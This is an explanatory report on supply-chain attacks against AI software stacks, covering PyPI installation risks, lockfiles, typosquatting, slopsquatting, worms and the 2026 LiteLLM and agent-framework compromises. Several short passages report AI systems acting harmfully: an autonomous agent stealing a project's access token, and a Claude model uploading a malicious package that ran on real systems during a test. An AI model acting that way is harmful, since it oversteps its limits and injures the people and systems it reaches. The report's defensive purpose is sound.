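# Software supply-chain risk in AI stacks: package registries, hidden telemetry and software bills of materials

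## What is an AI stack made of, and what does it mean to control one?

An AI stack is the software, model files, data and outside services used to build and run an AI system. The operator, the organisation that runs the system and is responsible for it, usually wrote only a small part of the stack. Companies, university groups and volunteers wrote the rest, which the operator downloads or rents. The software supply chain is the people, sites and machines through which these parts arrive. An attack on the supply chain reaches its victim through something the victim already trusts. Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* (2026) gives examples of such trusted things, including a dependency (a piece of outside software that a program needs), the pipeline that builds it and the token that publishes it. Operators can also lose control without an attack, when a tool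 sends data to its maker by default or when a project's maintainers stop fixing it.

### A support assistant and its layers

A small company might run an AI assistant on its customer-support page. When a customer types a question, the company's own program looks up related passages from its manuals in a vector database, which stores text as lists of numbers so that a search can find passages of similar meaning. The program combines the question and passages into a prompt and sends it to LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that accepts requests in one format and forwards them to whichever model the company has chosen. Most requests go to an open model, one whose files anyone may download, running on the company's own graphics cards. An outside developer fine-tuned this model (trained it further) for support conversations and published it on the model hub Hugging Face. vLLM, an open-source inference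 server, loads the model and produces the answers. Hard questions go to a commercial provider's model instead. A hosted tracing service keeps a copy of every exchange so the company's developers can find out why an answer went wrong.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) divides stacks like this one into four layers: software that gathers data, software that trains models, software that puts models to use, and a shared base of containers, build systems and monitoring. The company mostly handles packages, which are archives of code, each with a name and a version number. Some packages are frameworks, which determine the structure of the programs built on them; vLLM, for example, is built on PyTorch. The company also handles model files, which hold the weights, the numbers that training produced. A reviewer can read a package's source code, but nobody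 can infer a model's behaviour by looking at its weights, and this difference will matter for nearly every defence.

The assistant depends on two sets of data. The downloaded model was trained on data the company has probably never seen, and the company's own vector database holds the manuals. A build pipeline, the automated steps that turn source code into a release, produces each package, and the company has its own pipeline for assembling the assistant. These pipelines hold credentials for registries and production machines, so they matter more than their size suggests. The commercial model and the tracing service run on machines that the company cannot inspect.

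Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference AI stack of 48 open-source projects with documented production use. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and counting indirect dependencies as well gives 11,508 packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and their dependencies add about 309 million, so the stack has nearly four lines of dependency code for every line in the projects that somebody chose. The support assistant is far smaller than this, and much of the code in any installed package never runs. The count also omits the indirect dependencies of components written in C and C++, which the researchers did not try to trace.

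### What one installation command does

A developer at the company installs the inference server by typing `pip install vllm`. pip is Python's standard installer, and by default it fetches packages from PyPI, Python's public package registry. According to its documentation, pip works in four stages: it reads the request, works out which packages to install, builds any that need building, and installs them.

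Control over a stack starts to weaken when the installer works out which packages are needed. pip's *Dependency Resolution* explains this process with an imaginary package called tea, which needs a spoon, hot water and tea leaves. At the start, pip has no list of what those three need, so it downloads package files to find out. It then does the same for the packages they name, until nothing is missing. The packages it finds beyond those three are transitive dependencies. If several versions of a package satisfy the stated constraints, pip picks the newest.

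vLLM (2026) lists 69 direct dependencies for version 0.21.0, released on 15 May. Its developers fixed 16 of them, including PyTorch, to an exact version and gave 31 a range or a minimum. They set no limit on the remaining 22, which include the numerical library numpy and the image library pillow. Two developers who run the same install command a week apart can therefore get different code.

Each of the 69 has its own requirements. NVIDIA's *Package Index*, an inventory of one finished container that serves an open model, lists about 170 Python entries, several of them second versions of the same package, and nearly 200 operating-system packages. One of the Python entries is a command-line tool for a web-hosting service, which an operator is very unlikely to have requested for serving a language model.

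Pip's *Secure installs* warns that, by default, pip does not check for remote tampering and runs arbitrary code from packages. Some of that code runs during installation, because a package may come as source code that pip has to build by running instructions that the package's author wrote. According to pip's *More on Dependency Resolution*, pip must run this build just to learn the package's dependencies, so a stranger's code can run before pip has selected the package for installation.

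Other code runs when a program loads the package, as most developers expect. Fewer expect an installed package to run code every time Python starts, even if no program uses the package. A package can do this by leaving behind a .pth file, because Python executes any line in that file that begins with "import" at startup, as Python's *site* documentation notes. Warsaw (2026), in *PEP 829*, proposed a more orderly replacement, partly because attackers had exploited these files. Python 3.15 adopts it, and versions from 3.18 on will ignore the old import lines. The replacement still lets a package run code at startup, though in a form that is easier to audit, and Warsaw acknowledges that it does not eliminate the risk.

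All of this code runs with the rights of the account that started it. If the developer's account can open the file that contains the company's cloud password, any of those packages can open it too.

### Pins, hashes, signatures and tokens

The simplest restraint is a version pin. A developer who writes `litellm==1.82.6` instead of `litellm` gets only that version. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) estimated that 40 to 50 percent of all LiteLLM installations were unpinned and took the newest version, based on downloads during the first of two compromises of LiteLLM in 2026. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, the compromise did not affect users of the gateway's official container image, whose dependencies were pinned.

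Pinning one package still allows the versions of its dependencies to change. A lockfile prevents this by fixing the exact version of every package in the dependency tree. It should also record a hash of each package file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Many developers use the command `pip freeze` to make a lockfile, but PyPI does not count its output as one because it lists names and versions without hashes. Tags in the version-control system Git require the same caution, because a tag's owner can later point it at different code, whereas a commit identifier is a hash of the content.

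When a developer turns on hash checking, pip by default refuses any package without a recorded hash, including transitive dependencies, because an attacker would need only one unchecked package. The operator has to keep the hashes in their own files. PyPI also supplies hashes with its downloads, and these catch damaged transfers. They offer little protection against tampering because they come from the same place as the files, so an attacker who can replace a file may also be able to replace its hash.

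A lockfile protects only the builds of the team that keeps it. FutureSearch, an AI research company, points out that if the team publishes a library whose metadata accepts any recent LiteLLM, anyone newly installing that library gets the latest compatible release, regardless of the team's lockfile. A hash in the lockfile shows only that a file hasn't changed since the lockfile was made, so if the file was already malicious then, every later check will pass.

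Signatures add evidence of a file's origin. The producer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. This check doesn't show the operator what the file does. Cesarano and Monperrus note that an attacker who compromises the producer's pipeline can put malicious code into a release that still gets a valid signature, because the legitimate system signs it.

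Access tokens are strings of characters that stand in for a login, and generally anyone who has one can use it. One kind lets its holder publish new versions of a package. Another, usually called an API key, lets its holder send requests to a model provider at the key owner's expense. Ordinary PyPI tokens are long-lived, so a thief can use one months after stealing it. PyPI instead recommends Trusted Publishers, an arrangement in which a build platform such as GitHub obtains a short-lived token for each release. A thief has to use that token almost immediately, and the maintainers have no long-lived token to replace after a break-in.

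### Four tests of control

An operator controls an AI stack to the extent that it can say what is running, where the data goes, who can change the system, and how to return it to a known state. Control does not guarantee security, because a company could know exactly which packages it runs and still run an unsafe one. But a company that cannot answer these questions will struggle to notice an attack or recover from it.

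A list of the packages somebody chose is not enough to tell what an AI stack is running. A container image may combine several older images with packages from several registries, and no single file lists everything in it. The remedy usually proposed is a software bill of materials (SBOM), which *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) defines as a machine-readable inventory of software components. Models are also hard to identify, because engineers often shrink them by storing their numbers less precisely, and a shrunken copy may keep the original's name even though it gives slightly different answers.

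The assistant's prompts contain customers' names and complaints. They pass through the gateway, then some go to the commercial provider, and all go to the tracing service. The company arranged these flows, but to pass the test of knowing where its data goes, it must also know about any that its packages open on their own.

The answer to who can change the system is longer than most operators would guess:

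| Part of the assistant | Who outside the company can change it | What it holds or sees |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM gateway | Anyone able to publish LiteLLM or one of its dependencies | Keys for model providers; every prompt |
| vLLM server | Anyone able to publish vLLM or one of its dependencies | Prompts and answers; the model files |
| Vector database | Its maintainers, and those of its dependencies | Copies of the company's manuals |
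| Fine-tuned model | Whoever controls the Hugging Face account that published it | The prompts it processes |
| Commercial model | The provider | The prompts sent to it |
| Tracing service | The vendor | Every exchange, customer details included |

Such a change reaches the downloaded parts only with the next download, and an operator can hold it off with pins and hashes, but it can reach the hosted parts at any time. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent over three months. An operator who had tuned prompts and filters to the earlier behaviour would then have been using them with a model that behaved differently.

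With a good lockfile, a team can come close to returning LiteLLM or vLLM to a known state by reinstalling last week's versions. Other parts of the stack depend on each other in ways that no package manager records. The index in the vector database works only with the model that turned the text into numbers. If a team replaces that model and keeps the old index, the assistant continues to answer without any error message, but from less relevant passages. A fine-tuned model may come as an adapter, a small file of adjustments that needs the exact base model it was trained on. If a commercial provider has withdrawn the old version of its model, the team can't restore it. And if malicious code has read the company's keys, the thief can still use them after a reinstall, until someone revokes them.

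### Why AI stacks attract attackers

AI stacks change quickly. vLLM had 15 releases between 20 January and 15 May 2026, about one every eight days. Support for new models usually comes with new releases, so a team that delays upgrading may be unable to run them. But each upgrade also adds code that few people have examined yet.

The dependency trees are also unusually wide. vLLM has 69 direct dependencies, while *PyPitfall* (2025) found an average of 2.6 across 378,573 packages on PyPI. The average package also had 129.6 transitive dependencies, counting repeats within the tree. An attacker who wants to get into the support assistant can look for the most careless maintainer of any package vLLM depends on, directly or indirectly, instead of trying to get past vLLM's own developers.

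In the example code that LiteLLM publishes, a program connects to the gateway with the word "anything" in the field for its API key, because the gateway holds the providers' real keys. Keeping those keys in one place is convenient for developers but would also make them easier to steal. PyPI puts LiteLLM's installations at roughly 15 to 20 million a week. The security company Trend Micro traced the first LiteLLM compromise to a campaign that spread through general developer tools and did not specifically target AI infrastructure, though the credentials the gateway held made it valuable to the attackers.

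## How does malicious code get into packages from public registries?

An attacker can get malicious code into an AI stack by publishing a new package and getting people to install it, or by adding code to a package they already install. Most malware on PyPI comes in new packages, as PyPI noted after the LiteLLM compromise, but many of the AI cases of 2026 involved established ones. With an established package, the attacker doesn't have to lure anyone into installing it, because unpinned installations fetch the next release automatically.

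### Look-alike names

Anyone can register an unclaimed name on PyPI, and users can't tell from a package's name who owns it. Typosquatters exploit this by choosing a name that is one typo away from a popular package's name, or one that seems to belong to a well-known family of packages.

In April 2026 the malicious package azure-ai-agentserver-githubcopilot appeared on PyPI. Strobes' *MAL-2026-2831* (2026), an entry in a threat database, classifies it as a typosquat, although the name contains no misspelling. The name combines terms from Microsoft's products, so a developer in a hurry could easily mistake the package for an official one.

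PyPI now automatically flags suspicious names when someone creates a project, according to its review of the year (PyPI, 2025). It has also cut the number of projects an uploader can create from 40 an hour to four a day, as bernat.tech's *PyCon US 2026 Packaging Summit Recap* reports. This limit helps less against anyone with many accounts. PyPI described one spam campaign that used over 250 accounts to publish more than 1,500 projects, and 250 accounts could still create 1,000 a day under the new limit. Operators can protect themselves by copying a package's name from the project's own documentation and recording it in a lockfile, so that nobody has to retype it.

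### Dependency confusion

Many organisations keep some packages on their own index and tell pip to search it alongside PyPI. If both indexes have a package of the same name, pip gives neither priority and normally takes the highest version number. An attacker who learns the name of an internal package can therefore register that name on PyPI with a higher version.

In December 2022, PyTorch's nightly builds, the test versions released every day, depended on a package called torchtriton, which the PyTorch team hosted on its own index but had not registered on PyPI. Someone else registered the name there. From 25 to 30 December, people who used pip to install the nightly build on Linux got the malicious version, which collected files from their home directories, including login keys, and sent them out. The stable releases were unaffected. The team renamed the dependency and put a placeholder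 on PyPI under the new name so that nobody else could claim it.

According to PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023), administrators removed about 500 projects in 2020 and about 27,000 in 2021, mostly because of dependency confusion.

A team can stop attackers from publishing packages under its internal names by reserving those names on the public registry, as PyTorch did. It can also set its installer to fetch each package from a specified site, or put a private mirror between its machines and PyPI. A lockfile with hashes also helps.

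### Names that coding models invent

Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can ask a model for code, see which package names it makes up, publish malicious code under one of them and wait for someone to install it on a model's recommendation. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. It works only if models invent the same names repeatedly.

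*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) measured how often language models recommend packages that don't exist. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked the recommended packages against the registries' lists. On average, 5.2 percent of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent for open-source models. The models invented more than 205,000 different names. The researchers then reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each, and in 43 percent of cases the same name came back every time. This repetition makes it easier for an attacker to find an invented name and register a malicious package under it.

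Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the experiment with five newer models and 199,840 generated code samples. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the package mentions were invented, about the same rate as for the commercial models of 2024. The open models had caught up with the commercial ones. Earlier versions of the paper used static package lists, while the latest checks every name against the live registries. This check found 26 names that were not invented, because the models had correctly imported packages whose module name differs from their package name. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker could register one of them and reach users of competing products.

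The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) summarized a talk on what appears to be an earlier stage of this experiment. The summary lists two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5), OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2. The results therefore don't cover the stronger models released since the spring.

People install packages whose names AI models invented. The researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending one called huggingface-cli, registered the name with an empty package and recorded more than 30,000 downloads in three months. In January 2026 a researcher at the security company Aikido registered the npm name react-codeshift, which blends the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The name had first appeared in a batch of 47 AI-written instruction files for coding agents, and agents were already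 trying to run the package. Both packages were harmless, but attackers also use such names. Churilov found that at least 23 of the names models suggested had previously hosted malware, and someone registered another suggested name and used it for malware after the test runs.

TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* tested models and agents on 100 programming tasks and found that coding agents that search the web before answering invent fewer package names. The plain models usually invented none, but occasionally produced two to four when a task called for several unfamiliar libraries. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a filter for models that run on a developer's own machine. It extracts package names from the code in each answer, checks them, and makes the model try again if one looks false. The filter also examines each package's metadata, because a check that the name exists would miss a false name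 that an attacker has registered. A team that lets agents install packages could go further and allow only packages that a person has approved.

### Stolen accounts and tokens

An attacker with a maintainer's login or token can publish a new release of a package that thousands of users already trust. The first LiteLLM compromise happened this way.

Phishing is one way for attackers to get a package maintainer's login. Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, lists a July 2025 campaign that used the address pypj.org, one letter away from the real pypi.org. PyPI had required two-factor login for publishing since the start of 2024, but many people use six-digit codes from a phone app as their second factor, and a fake site can pass a code on to the real one before it expires. A hardware key resists this because it responds only to the genuine address. PyPI now asks people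 who use codes to confirm by email any login from an unfamiliar device. By the end of 2025, 52 percent of its active users had a phishing-resistant second factor.

An attacker with a stolen token can upload packages without logging in, so two-factor login doesn't stop them. In May 2026, attackers used a stolen token to upload three malicious versions of durabletask, a Microsoft package for running long workflows, bypassing Microsoft's build pipeline, according to Halting Problems' *Microsoft DurableTask Python SDK PyPI Hijacking*. The security company StepSecurity found that attackers used the same contributor's account again in June, this time on GitHub. Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its GitHub repositories, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users*. The planted code stole credentials from developers who opened a repository in an AI coding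 tool such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI. The attackers had either kept their access to the contributor's GitHub account after the May attack or regained it.

Trusted Publishers let projects upload packages without a stored token that could be stolen. They accounted for about 30 percent of new file uploads to PyPI by May 2026, up from about 10 percent a year earlier. npm and several other registries support the same arrangement. A project that switches also has to delete its old token, which otherwise keeps working. Participants at the May packaging summit wanted PyPI to offer to delete the old token during setup.

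### Abuse of a project's build automation

Some attackers have no maintainer's credentials at first and instead get the project's own build pipeline to publish malicious code for them. This happened in December 2024 to Ultralytics, which makes widely used image-recognition software. Its automation on GitHub responded to proposed changes from strangers and copied the name of the proposed branch into a script. An attacker put a command in the branch name, and the build machine executed it. The attacker then tampered with files saved for later builds, and the next official release contained a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. The release meant to fix the problem contained the same program. Trusted Publishers could not have prevented this, because the genuine pipeline had built and published the files.

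To address each step of such an attack, PyPI advises maintainers to avoid the GitHub trigger that runs workflows with the project's privileges when a stranger proposes a change, treat outside text as data and never as part of a command, pin the pipeline's tools to exact commits, and require a person to approve each release. A free program called Zizmor finds many of these mistakes automatically.

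### Worms

A worm combines and automates these thefts. Shai-Hulud, which spread through npm in September 2025, searched each infected machine for credentials. If it found an npm token, it published infected releases of the other packages that the token's owner maintained. Installing one of those releases infected another machine, and the search began again there. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages. Larson lists a second wave in November 2025 and a variant, Mini Shai-Hulud, in April and May 2026. The worm exploits insecure build pipelines as well as developers' tokens, according to the Python Software Foundation's *Everything Security at PyCon US 2026* (2026).

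During the spring wave, attackers also compromised version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the Python library for using the French company Mistral's models. Microsoft Threat Intelligence (2026) reported in May that this version downloaded and ran a file named transformers.pyz. The name resembles that of Hugging Face's popular Transformers library, so the file would hardly stand out on a machine used for AI work. The timing is consistent with the worm being responsible, but Microsoft was still investigating and its notice did not connect the compromise to the worm.

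Larson's advice to maintainers is "Can't steal what you don't have". A worm stops at any machine that holds no publishing token, and requiring a person to approve a release also interrupts its spread. Users can protect themselves with a cooldown, which means waiting before they install a new release, since worms depend on people installing new releases quickly.

### Microsoft's Agent Framework

On 17 November 2026 someone published two malicious releases of agent-framework, Microsoft's library for building AI agents. According to McCarthy, Piper and Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, written for the security company Wiz, version 1.26.1 appeared on PyPI at 20:35 UTC and version 1.26.2 at 21:08. Both were gone by about 21:30. The library gets about 41,000 downloads a week, or about 220 every 55 minutes at an even rate.

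Both releases contained a program that collected passwords and keys from the computer's settings, other running programs and the files where developer tools, including Hugging Face's, store logins. It also requested access tokens for Microsoft's Azure cloud on behalf of the machine it ran on. The attackers had disguised it as telemetry, using file names and descriptions that suggested routine diagnostics.

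The second release used new file names, so a search for only the first release's files would have missed it. It also requested the short-lived tokens that GitHub issues to build jobs. Their short life doesn't prevent misuse, because malware already running inside a job can request a new one. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* describes build pipelines as the most exposed, because any pipeline that freshly installed the package in that window ran the stealer with all of the job's access. A loose requirement such as `agent-framework>=1.26` was enough to install a malicious release.

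The attackers sent the stolen data to a free public service for inspecting web requests, which limited the damage. McCarthy and colleagues confirmed that the service captured at most 50 requests. Fewer machines may have been affected, since one machine could send several requests.

Microsoft had not explained the break-in by 22 November, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked*. The evidence suggests that the attacker uploaded the package directly to PyPI. Microsoft's repository contained neither the malicious code nor a release numbered 1.26.1, and the upload lacked the source archive and matching core package that the project normally publishes. A stolen token would explain this, as in the durabletask case, but McCarthy and colleagues have not linked the two incidents. Users could have spotted the mismatch between PyPI and the repository before installing,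 and provenance attestations make such checks easier to automate.

### When the hostile code runs

What malware can steal depends on when it runs. Code that runs during installation is often on a developer's laptop or a build machine, where there are likely to be publishing tokens. Shai-Hulud ran through npm's installation scripts, which suit a worm because it can use stolen tokens to publish infected packages. On PyPI, a team can prevent most code from running during installation by accepting only wheels, which are ready-built packages that pip unpacks without running the author's build instructions.

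The malicious code in mistralai ran when a program imported the library. The code in a compromised April 2026 release of lightning, a framework for training models, did the same, according to the title of an article in the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) found compromised npm packages of AsyncAPI, a standard for describing how programs exchange messages, that also ran malicious code on import. Distributing Python packages as wheels does not prevent this. A build machine that installs such a package without using it may not run the malicious code, but a production server that loads the package will, and production servers hold the keys for model providers and customer data.

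The agent-framework stealer used one of the .pth files described earlier to run every time Python started. Because pip is a Python program, an administrator who runs it in the affected environment to check the installed version starts the stealer again. Searching the disk for the files with a tool that does not use Python is safer.

### How quickly PyPI removes malware

PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66 percent of them within four hours and 92 percent within a day. The slowest took four days. Larson's update counts over 2,800 reports in the year between the 2025 and 2026 editions of PyCon US, the main American Python conference.

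These handling times exclude the period before anyone reports a package. When attackers compromised telnyx, a communications library, in March 2026, an hour and 45 minutes passed before the first report. PyPI blocked the release nearly two hours later, so the handling time would leave out almost half of the exposure.

PyPI quarantines suspicious projects, which stops people from easily installing them while an administrator investigates. It now gives extra weight to reports from trusted researchers, which can trigger the quarantine automatically, as they did for the telnyx package. Deleted files stay available at their old web addresses, and attackers have sent victims links to them because the addresses belong to PyPI.

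Another change protects people who pin their versions. Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). Before then, a publisher could add files to a release at any time, so an attacker with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to a version that users had trusted for years. When a user requested that exact version, the installer might have selected the new file, unless a lockfile with hashes prevented it. PyPI knew of no attack that had used this gap. Some projects did rely on late uploads to support new versions of Python, but among its 15,000 most popular packages, PyPI found only 56 that had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release.

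### Should registries vet packages before publication?

Even with all these measures, anyone can publish a package, and PyPI deals with most malware only after it is available. Inspecting each package before publication seems safer. A reviewer might well have stopped the agent-framework releases because they were so unlike Microsoft's usual ones.

PyPI received more than 3.9 million new files in 2025. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take 325,000 hours, a year's work for roughly 190 full-time staff, and a well-hidden stealer may take longer to find. The registry has one full-time safety and security engineer, Mike Fiedler. At the May summit, Fiedler reported that new projects had tripled since December 2024, to about 24,000 a month, while malware reports had risen two and a half times. Reviewing only new projects would take less time, but it would miss every takeover of an established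 package. OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* found that account takeovers became more frequent in the first months of 2026.

AI adds to the work of screening packages. *PyPI packages are increasing rapidly* (2026), by the developer of a malware detector, attributes a 30 percent rise in weekly releases since 2025 to AI, and notes that many recent packages written with little human review set off the detector. Each false alarm takes time to investigate. AI models can also produce malware. In July 2026, according to a BleepingComputer report summarised by Toolradar, one of Anthropic's Claude models built a malicious package and uploaded it to PyPI during a faulty security test, and the package ran on 15 real systems.

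Automated scanning before release looks more realistic than human review. Participants at the summit suggested that PyPI could show a new file to malware scanners for a day before installers can see it. Joongi Kim, whose company Lablup copies the whole of PyPI and scans it every month, proposed that organisations publish signed scan results so that no single team has to do all the scanning. The malicious releases of agent-framework and telnyx were each available for no more than a day, so a day's delay would have kept them from installers if the scanners had recognised the malware. The delay would also apply to urgent security fixes, so PyPI would need an exception for them, which attackers would try to use.

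The other obstacle is money, because companies download from PyPI for free and donors pay for its security staff. Fiedler told Talk Python To Me (2026) that paying for focused security work produces good results, but that there is not enough capacity or time. Scanning every release would require much more of both, and until someone pays for it, operators have to do most of the checking themselves.

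## What happened in the two LiteLLM compromises of 2026?

Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026, on 24 March and 21 October. In March they stole a publishing token and uploaded two releases directly to PyPI. In October they took over LiteLLM's release pipeline, which its developers had rebuilt after the first attack, and used it to build and sign the malicious version.

### Why a gateway is worth attacking

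LiteLLM connects programs to more than 100 language models, according to Wiz's *Three’s a Crowd*. Developers can use it as a library in their own programs or run it as a proxy server, like the gateway in the support assistant. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, points out that the proxy keeps the providers' keys in a database, so one break-in exposes every model account behind it.

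LiteLLM also runs on many machines whose owners never chose to install it. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) lists DSPy, MLflow and CrewAI among the popular AI tools that can install it as a dependency. In March, FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88 percent of which had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions. LiteLLM is installed so often that a malicious release can reach thousands of machines within minutes. pepy.tech's *litellm* page shows 114 million downloads in the 30 days to 5 December 2026.

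### March: a security scanner exposes the publishing token

The March attack began in Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that searches software for known vulnerabilities. Many teams run it automatically in their build pipelines. In late February an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw stole a powerful access token from the Trivy project by exploiting the GitHub trigger that PyPI tells maintainers to avoid. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, so an intruder whose old access still worked may have seen the new ones.

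TeamPCP, a criminal group that attacks security and AI tools for money, used the remaining access about three weeks later. According to SOCRadar, at 17:43 UTC on 19 March the group moved 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's main GitHub build step to malicious code. Four minutes later it published a malicious version of the scanner. Pipelines that requested the build step by one of those tags got the attackers' code under a version number they had previously used safely.

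LiteLLM's pipeline installed Trivy without pinning it to a specific version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, lists this as one of three causes. The other two were that all the pipeline's steps shared one environment and that this environment permanently held the credentials for publishing to PyPI and the container registries. Trivy needed to read the code it scanned, but this setup also let it read the token used to publish LiteLLM's releases.

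The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 at 10:52. CloudSEK, a threat-intelligence company, wrote that LiteLLM's build had produced and published the malicious releases, while LiteLLM described a direct upload that bypassed the build. Asked about the difference, CloudSEK told The Hacker News (2026) that the accounts cover different stages of one attack, getting a token and using it.

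The evidence supports a direct upload to PyPI. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) notes that LiteLLM's GitHub repository had no release or tag matching version 1.82.8, just as Microsoft's repository had none for agent-framework 1.26.1.

### What the March malware took, and the bug that exposed it

In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the proxy server's code and ran only when a program loaded that code. Version 1.82.8 added a .pth file, so the malware also ran whenever Python started.

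The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials, keys for logging in to other machines, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. It also read the settings where developers usually keep their OpenAI and Anthropic keys. It encrypted all this and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address unrelated to the real project. If the transfer failed, the malware created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded the data there.

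Some victims ran LiteLLM on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across a group of machines called a cluster. If the malware found a Kubernetes access token, it read the secrets stored for the whole cluster and tried to install a backdoor on every machine in it, so one infected container could expose services unrelated to AI.

A FutureSearch engineer noticed the attack because it crashed a machine. A plugin in the code editor Cursor had installed LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. The .pth file started a second Python process to do the stealing, but each new Python process ran the .pth file again and started another, until the machine crashed. The attackers had not intended this. The engineer used the coding agent Claude Code to help trace the crash to LiteLLM, and FutureSearch reported the release to PyPI.

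The attackers then tried to slow the response. Hundreds of bots spammed the public discussion on the project's GitHub page, and someone using the project owner's account closed the issue as "not planned". FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely also taken over the LiteLLM author's accounts.

### Forty minutes or two and a half hours?

LiteLLM wrote that the malicious versions were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, and many later accounts repeat this figure. PyPI's incident report gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with the first user report arriving after 1 hour and 19 minutes.

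PyPI's figure is more credible, partly because PyPI carried out the quarantine. A quarantine after 40 minutes would have come at about 11:19 UTC, before FutureSearch's discovery, which the security company Integrity360 puts at 11:48. Integrity360 dates the quarantine to 13:38, somewhat later than PyPI's figures imply. LiteLLM tells users to treat any installation up to 16:00 that day as suspect, and an operator searching old logs should use that longer window.

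FutureSearch counted about 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole attack. Neither figure measures the number of victims, because an automated build may download the same package many times a day, and some downloaded copies never run.

### How many organisations did the March attack affect?

In August 2026 CloudSEK published a list of more than 2,500 organisations, including NVIDIA, Cisco and Volkswagen, that it associated with the LiteLLM attack. It had obtained files that it believes the attackers captured from build pipelines, and it compiled the list by identifying whose systems each file came from. CloudSEK describes the organisations as "potentially exposed", because being on the list doesn't prove that anyone used a stolen credential.

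CloudSEK also reported 434,000 exposed pipelines. The company told The Hacker News that this number counts captured files and transfers of stolen data, which it had not deduplicated into distinct pipelines or jobs.

Most of the listed organisations were exposed through Trivy before the malicious LiteLLM releases existed. SOCRadar examined 2,188 of the records and found that 2,085 of the organisations, or 95 percent, first appeared before 24 March. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the malicious Trivy version came out. The other 103 organisations first appeared on 24 March, the day of the LiteLLM attack, and Trivy may have exposed some of those too. LiteLLM may also have exposed organisations already on the list, or developers' laptops that a collection of pipeline files would miss. Readers can therefore learn a good deal about the whole campaign from the list, but little about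 how many organisations LiteLLM itself exposed.

The numbers beside each name also need careful interpretation. One organisation's 3,459 exposed secrets came from only six files, which could mean that a pipeline printed all its settings into a log. Volkswagen's entry has 2,242 pipeline runs but no secrets. The records include AWS access keys for 321 organisations and OpenAI keys for 157.

A few organisations have confirmed harm. Mercor, which recruits specialists to help train AI models, said the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it and that it had contained unauthorised activity. Two other cases involved Trivy but not LiteLLM. The security company Checkmarx traced a break-in to credentials stolen through Trivy; the attackers entered its GitHub repositories and published malicious software from there. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, concluded with high confidence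 that attackers had used the Trivy compromise to enter a European Commission cloud account, from which they took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data.

The FBI warned in July that criminals were likely to use the stolen credentials long after the original attack, and SOCRadar saw a broker on Telegram offering data from the campaign. Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP.

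### October: an exposed key that nobody revoked

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the company's account, traces the October attack to a mistake on 27 May. Someone at LiteLLM added a configuration file to a public GitHub repository without noticing that it held the master key to an internal system, the LiteLLM Agent Platform. The team soon saw the error, overwrote the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but it never revoked the master key, which still worked more than four months later.

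The Agent Platform was an experimental tool that ran AI agents and let them propose changes to code on GitHub, which required a GitHub token. The team had given it an unrestricted token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. A separate account with permission only to propose changes would have been enough for the agents and far less useful to a thief.

On 10 October an attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took the owner's token. GitHub issues this kind of token after a two-factor login and doesn't ask for the second factor again, even for sensitive changes. The attacker could now alter all of LiteLLM's repositories. The attacker also added workflows to internal repositories and used them to collect the secrets available to LiteLLM's build jobs, including similar tokens belonging to two engineers.

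The attacker next tried to change the repository that controls releases so that it would fetch LiteLLM's code from a malicious copy. The attacker could use the engineers' identities to make the change look like an ordinary proposal, but the repository accepted approvals from very few people, and the attacker couldn't get one. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and make the change directly, which left more obvious traces in the logs.

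LiteLLM's release approval rule should also have blocked the attacker. Normally, an engineer starts a release and a special account approves it, and that account works only from a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the team had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, so that any two engineers could start and approve a release between them. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and another's to approve it. Wang adds that the owner's token would have let the attacker relax the rule anyway, though that would have drawn more attention.

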